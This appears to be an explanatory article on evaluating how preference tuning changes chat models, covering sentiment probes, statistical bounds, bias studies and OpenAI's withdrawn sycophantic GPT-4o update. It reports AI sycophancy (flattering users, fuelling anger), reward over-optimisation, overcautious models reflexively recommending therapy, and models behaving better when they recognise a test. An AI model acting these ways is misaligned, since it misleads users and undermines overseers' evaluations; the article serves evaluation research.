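Measurements inside a model can change even when its scores barely move. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) tuned three small models with six methods and had GPT-5.4-mini score their answers to general questions. Qwen3-4B averaged 7.35 before tuning and 7.39 after DPO. But after DPO, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations was worse at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. The researchers describe such measurements as diagnostic, not causal, so they don't show that readers would notice a difference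 in the text.

### One word in a film review

Token probabilities can reveal a change in sentiment without sampling. Curt Tigges showed this in an April 2023 analysis for EleutherAI, an AI research group. He started from the same film-review version of GPT-2 as Hugging Face's demonstration and tuned it to write negative reviews. The reward was a sentiment classifier's probability that a text was negative, with a KL penalty. Training changed only the last two of the model's twelve layers.

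Tigges gave both models the prompt "This movie was really" and compared each model's logits for "bad" and "good" as the next word. The difference between the two logits is a log-odds, as it is with a classifier's two logits.

| | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "bad" minus logit of "good" | −0.09 | 2.02 |
| Odds of "bad" against "good" | 0.91 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Chance of "bad" if the next word is one of the two | 48% | 88% |

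The gap grew by 2.10, which multiplies the odds by e^2.10, or about eight. The text also changed, from "good" with the reference model to "bad" with the tuned model.

Tigges then copied parts of the tuned model's internal activations into the reference model. Copying the outputs of two attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, was enough to make the reference model favour "bad". This is evidence that those components account for some of the change, but the reference model was almost evenly balanced between the words, so a small change would have been enough to switch its preference.

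All of this concerns one prompt, a limitation Tigges acknowledges. The prompt also calls for an adjective, and few review openings lead so directly to a choice between praise and criticism. To cover more cases, an evaluator could write a positive and a negative continuation for each held-out prompt and calculate how much tuning changed the log-odds between them. These values have no sampling noise, so their standard error reflects only differences between prompts and continuations.

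The same change in log-odds can have much less effect on what people read. If the reference model had started with a gap of −4, an increase of 2.10 would raise the chance of "bad" from 2% to 13%. The model would still usually write "good", and at a temperature of zero it would always do so. An increase of only 0.1 would raise an even chance to 52.5%. Few readers would notice that change, and 400 completions would probably be too small a sample to reveal it.

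Even smaller changes can be detected from a model's output probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the first output token. Across many altered versions of five models, this test ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, versus 67% for a method that compared sampled texts. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA updates were much harder to detect because they changed the weights far less. A positive result shows only that the model is different, not whether its reviews are happier or sadder.

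### Wording a null result

"The tuning had no effect" is almost never a justified conclusion from a flat score. An upper bound is more accurate. Suppose the check with 400 prompts finds a shift of 1 point, with the same standard error of 2.8. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to 7 points, so the evaluator could write:

On 400 held-out review openings, the tuned model's share of positive completions was 1 point higher than the reference model's (95% interval −5 to 7). This result is compatible with no change, and a gain of more than 7 points is unlikely. An instruction to be cheerful raised the share of positive completions by 15 points, as measured by the same classifier.

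The bound applies to the classifier's labels. If the error rates are the same for both models and the evaluator knows them accurately, dividing this bound by their difference of 0.75 gives a bound of about 9 points on the true shift.

The bound has to come from the interval, not from the smallest detectable shift, which does not depend on the observed result. For example, an observed shift of 5 points would give an interval from about −1 to 11. That result would not be significant, but it would be compatible with a true gain of 8 points or more.

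The bound's usefulness depends on the smallest gain that would matter, which the developer should choose before the test. With an interval of −5 to 7 points, a developer who needed a gain of 10 points can conclude that this tuned model falls short, but one who needed only 5 would have to run a larger test to find out.

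## What do such checks show about modern chat models?

A sentiment check on a chat model can measure a change in tone, but somebody has to decide separately whether the change is welcome. Developers who tune GPT-2 on film reviews want positive text, whereas developers of chat models want helpful and safe answers, so a change in sentiment is usually a side effect. A higher score may come from a kinder reply to someone who has just failed an exam, which is probably an improvement, or from praise for a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine, which is dangerous. It may also come from a more cheerful description of the railway industry, which matters little.

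### Llama 2 before and after chat training

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, compared Meta's pretrained Llama 2 models with the chat models made from them, at four sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used BOLD, a collection of 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia that cover race, gender, religion, political ideology and profession. Each opening is six to nine words long. The word list VADER scored the opening and the continuation together on a scale from −1 to 1. These are some of the averages for the largest models:

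| Subject of the opening | Pretrained, 70B | Chat, 70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.34 | 0.43 | +0.09 |
| European Americans | 0.28 | 0.40 | +0.12 |
| Hispanic and Latino Americans | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| American actors | 0.28 | 0.44 | +0.16 |
| American actresses | 0.44 | 0.49 | +0.05 |
| Christianity | 0.29 | 0.52 | +0.23 |
| Islam | 0.34 | 0.50 | +0.16 |
| Sikhism | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
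| Fascism | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mental health professions | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.36 |
| Railway industry | 0.20 | 0.47 | +0.27 |

Touvron and colleagues conclude that the chat models are more positive than the pretrained ones, and the scores support this for nearly every group. Their description of ChatGPT as more neutral fits its scores for race (0.15 to 0.19) and religion, but not for actors (0.55) and actresses (0.65), where it had the highest scores of any model, or for professions (0.53 to 0.84).

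Whether chat training made the models more even-handed is less clear. The gap between scores for actors and actresses narrowed at every model size. Among religions, the difference between the highest and lowest score fell from 0.22 to 0.08 at 70 billion parameters, but at 13 billion it grew from 0.16 to 0.31 because the score for Islam rose to 0.71. The published averages have no standard errors, and such differences between model sizes suggest that scores for single groups are noisy. Equal scores are not always desirable either. Few people would want a model to write more positively about fascism, but its average score rose from −0.17 to 0.16 at 13 billion parameters.

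The comparison starts from the base model, so it cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning. Between the two measurements, Meta fine-tuned the models on example answers and then applied RLHF, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Tülu 3's published checkpoints would allow a cleaner comparison. Some of the positivity may have been intended. In one safety method, Meta gave the model extra instructions, collected its answers, and trained it to answer that way without the instructions. In three of the instructions it published, Meta asked for positive replies or a positive direction.

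Longer texts could also have raised the scores. VADER adds up the scores of the words in a text, with some adjustments, and converts the sum S to

S/√(S² + 15).

The word "good" counts for 1.9 points, so a text in which it is the only emotional word scores 0.44. With two such words a text scores 0.70, and with four it scores 0.89. If a chat model writes longer continuations in the same tone, its average score will probably rise.

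Refusals also complicate sentiment checks. In one of Touvron and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a "bomb drink" for a party, and the chat model refuses, treating the request as one about something illegal. The refusal mentions fun, safety and well-being, so a word list might well score it as positive. Touvron and colleagues used other measures for safety, including a toxicity classifier. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter model produced toxic text for 17% to 33% of prompts, depending on the group mentioned, while the chat model did so for at most 0.16%.

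### Positive text can still be biased

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran a similar check on Anthropic's early chat models. They asked each model to help finish sentences such as "The Atheist man was very", naming different races and religions. RLHF made the text much more positive about every group, but the researchers could not tell whether it had changed the differences between groups.

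Part of the difficulty was the classifier, Hugging Face's default at the time, which was a small model trained on sentences from film reviews. It gave a score very near zero to a continuation about an atheist who was sceptical of religious dogma and based his ethics on reason and observation. Bai and colleagues call this score questionable, and it may help explain the low average for atheists. In film reviews, "skeptical" and "critical" probably accompany complaints. A classifier error that affects one group more than others looks like bias in the language model, and it can remain after tuning even if the model treats the groups equally.

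Tuning can also make an old test unsuitable. Bai and colleagues had planned to measure gender bias from completions of sentences such as "The CEO was a". After RLHF, the models were less than a tenth as likely to use a gendered word in these completions, so any measured bias would have been mostly noise. After changing the wording, the researchers found that the tuned models' gender biases closely followed those of the underlying language models, and that the large tuned models resembled ordinary language models sampled at a lower temperature. A model can therefore write more warmly about everyone and still have its old associations between gender and occupation.

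*Aligning to What?* (2025) looks for bias that appears without any mention of a group. It compares models' attitudes towards speakers of African American English and Standard American English, following earlier work that found the strongest hidden biases in models trained with RLHF. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning before RLHF seemed to make such biases harder to change. A sentiment score on prompts that name a race or religion could rise throughout this training without revealing these biases.

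### A gap with no untuned model

A comparison with human text raises a different problem. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three chat models to imitate interviews and tweets by speakers of that dialect. They compared the results with 272 real interviews and about 110,000 tweets. VADER gave these average scores per sentence:

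| Source | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| People | 0.135 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.146 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.260 |

The paper's table labels the last model GPT-4o, but the method description identifies it as GPT-4o-mini. This model's average score is nearly twice the human average. The study provides no evidence that preference tuning made the model's text more positive, because it did not test any model from before tuning. All three models are tuned chat models, yet two of them scored close to the human average.

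The texts also differed in form. People in an interview stop, start again and give short answers, while the models wrote continuous life stories. According to the published totals, sentences average about 60 characters in the interviews and about 92 in GPT-4o-mini's imitations. (The paper gives the GPT total in words, but 92 words per sentence is implausible, so the unit is probably characters.) Longer sentences can get more extreme VADER scores.

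An evaluator could add part of the missing comparison by testing the base versions of the Llama and Gemma models, which Meta and Google have released. The prompts would need rewriting for base models. The comparison would still lack the base version of GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI has not released.

Dunlap and McCoy also read samples of the text and found stereotypes of poverty, absent fathers and violent streets. Some stereotypes appeared in cheerful sentences. In one GPT imitation, the narrator says of basketball, "I loved that sport. It was an escape." This reflects one of the stereotypes they criticise, that sport is the way out of a poor neighbourhood.

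### From sentiment to personality traits

Sentiment classifiers may not be accurate enough on chat replies even when positivity is the goal. *LMStyle Benchmark* (Chen, 2024) instructed chat models to reply to everyday remarks in a positive or negative style, then compared SiEBERT's scores with human ratings of how strongly each reply showed the style. The correlation was 0.17 for positive replies and 0.32 for negative ones. These figures may be low partly because replies in the same style differ little from each other. Even so, SiEBERT did poorly at predicting which of several positive replies people found most positive.

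Bai and colleagues also used an independent scorer, but it measured general quality instead of sentiment. They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They tuned chat models with one reward model and scored the outputs with the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second reward model gave lower scores than the first, which suggests over-optimisation. The researchers warn that the two reward models may still share errors.

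Other researchers have moved to classifiers for specific traits. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (*Open Character Training*, 2025) trained three small chat models to adopt each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and sycophantic ones. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and the researchers used DPO to train the small models to prefer those answers to their own ordinary ones. In a second stage, each small model wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in character, which the researchers then used for supervised fine-tuning of that model.

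To test whether the personas were recognisable, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 had produced a reply. In one test, the original chat model wrote the first reply in a conversation, in its usual neutral style. The tuned model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The researchers measured recognition with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of replies given a persona's label that really came from that persona, and R is the share of that persona's replies that the classifier found. Random guessing among 11 equally common personas would give about 0.09.

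| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO therefore produced personas that usually persisted after a neutral opening. The further gain came from supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. The classifier had learned from the same models' answers to other prompts, and it may have relied on recurring phrases that human readers would not associate with a persona.

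A second test compared the models before and after training more directly. The researchers told a model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without saying which it had chosen. GLM 4.5 Air then judged which trait the reply showed. From 25,000 such judgments, the researchers calculated a chess-style rating for each of about 150 traits. The average rank correlation between the three models' ratings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona, so the models had moved towards the same character. The ratings also showed which traits had become less common, which a single sentiment score cannot show.

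The researchers did only limited validation of the judge, GLM. When it compared the coherence of two replies, they kept only the verdicts that stayed the same after they swapped the order. This removes bias toward the first or second position, but not toward a certain style. GLM had also written the preferred answers for DPO, so it was not independent of the model it graded.

That relationship matters more when only one of the two models being compared learned from GLM's answers. GLM preferred the fully trained Llama to the same model with only a persona instruction in 89% of cases, but only the trained version had learned from GLM. It preferred the fully trained Llama to the DPO version in 77% of cases, and both of those had learned from GLM. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based judgments may be biased or circular, and recommend human raters and additional judges.

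### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-release tests in unusual detail.

| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed prompts | Generally good, including those for behaviour | No release test tracked sycophancy |
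| Small live trial with users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures were not detailed enough to show sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy was not explicitly flagged |

OpenAI released the update because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' unease, and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed its standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

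The live trial was not fully independent of the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also used those ratings to judge the new model. If users tend to approve of agreement, both the training and the trial would favour a more agreeable model. Hugging Face's demonstration has the same circularity.

OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter statement about the withdrawal, also cites too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account describes a controlled experiment that removed the new reward and kept everything else the same, so the causes remain uncertain.

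Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when live trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to sometimes have volunteers try new models before release.

In May, OpenAI's research on users' emotional reliance on the model was not yet part of its release process. By October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* included a new test set for emotional reliance. The addendum compares the versions of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August and 3 October 2025, using language models to grade the replies. Its main safety measure is the share of replies without disallowed content. This before-and-after comparison is much like a sentiment check, except that the graders apply a written policy instead of judging positivity. Since the two versions may differ in many ways, the comparison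 measures the effect of the whole update.

### Could a sentiment score tell warmth from flattery?

A sentiment classifier would probably have given high scores to many of the flattering replies, but also to kind and honest ones. Suppose a user wants to spend all their savings on a café. One model replies, "What a brilliant idea! You'll be wonderful at this." Another replies, "I can see how much you care about this, and I'd love it to work, but the rent would use up your savings by March." Both replies are warm, but only the second helps the user avoid a mistake. If the classifier's only input is the reply, its score can't reflect whether the plan was good.

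Sycophancy can also be negative in tone. OpenAI reports that the withdrawn update sometimes validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. A reply such as "You're right to be furious, your sister has treated you terribly" flatters the user by taking their side in a quarrel, but a sentiment classifier may well label it negative. A flat or falling sentiment score would therefore not rule out sycophancy.

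Caring language can itself be a fault. Some of Bai and colleagues' earlier models suggested therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attribute this to over-optimising for harmlessness and say it greatly limited the models' usefulness. A sentiment classifier could easily have scored the gentle wording as an improvement.

A sentiment classifier becomes more useful if the evaluator varies what the model is responding to. In this invented example, the evaluator submits an equal number of sound and unsound plans and counts the positive replies:

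| | Reference model | Warmer model | Flattering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive replies to sound plans | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| Positive replies to unsound plans | 30% | 62% | 74% |
| Average | 50% | 76% | 76% |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Both tuned models shift by 26 points on average. The warmer model's replies still differ as clearly between good and bad plans as before, while the flattering model praises both almost equally. The evaluator could also submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If tuning increases the praise only for the user's own work, flattery is the likely explanation.

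Even this design measures only tone. A reply can be gentle throughout and still advise against a plan, so someone has to read the replies to check whether the model told the user to go ahead. A classifier trained to detect sycophancy could help. Maiya and colleagues' classifier has separate labels for the loving and sycophantic personas, but its published F1 scores are averages over all 11 personas, so they don't show how often it confuses those two.

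### From test prompts to real use

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-5 showed similar drops in sycophancy on test prompts and in real use. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live trials, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The results probably agree partly because the fixed messages resembled real traffic. The live figures were preliminary, and agreement on one trait does not show that other tests predict behaviour equally well.

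Openings from Wikipedia are far from what people type into a chat window. Touvron and colleagues note that such benchmarks use single prompts, although context matters in a conversation, and do not capture long-term effects on users.

The mix of topics can matter as much as the realism of each prompt. Suppose a model flatters users in 2% of conversations about programming and 20% of those about personal problems. If 5% of the test prompts are about personal problems and the rest are about programming, the measured rate is 2.9%. If personal problems make up 30% of real conversations, the rate in use is 7.4%, although the model behaves the same way on each topic. The mix also changes over time. In its account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

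Personalisation adds variation that fixed prompts do not capture. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini asked the models benchmark and other questions from their own accounts. The models' answers varied more than their answers to the same questions outside any user's account. The researchers also simulated users in several ways, and only the simulation with a user profile produced at least as much variation as real users did. An average shift might therefore be accurate for users as a whole but badly wrong for some of them. OpenAI saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

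The best test of such predictions is to record them before release and compare them with what happens afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies this idea to several GPT-5-series models. The researchers simulated how each model would be used, predicted how often it would misbehave, and checked the predictions against real conversations. The analysis covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they made the predictions without knowing the outcomes, so they could not adjust the method to fit the results. They also tested whether realistic simulations make models less likely to recognise that they are being evaluated, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in real use. The real conversations had been filtered, partly for privacy, so the measured rates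 best describe the kinds of conversation that remained.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) sets up the same kind of comparison for the score of a classifier that predicts how engaged a user will be in a session with an assistant. The researchers score each version of the assistant on a fixed set of tests, then convert the difference in scores into a predicted change in engagement, with an interval. They fix the conversion before any of the users concerned see the new version, then compare the prediction with the change and interval from a live trial.

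An evaluator could use a sentiment score to predict, before release, how much more positive a model's replies will be in real conversations. A correct prediction would show that the test prompts represent real use well enough for that measure, but not that the measure is the right one. For example, if a model keeps users engaged by flattering them, a classifier could accurately predict the rise in engagement, and a live trial would confirm it.
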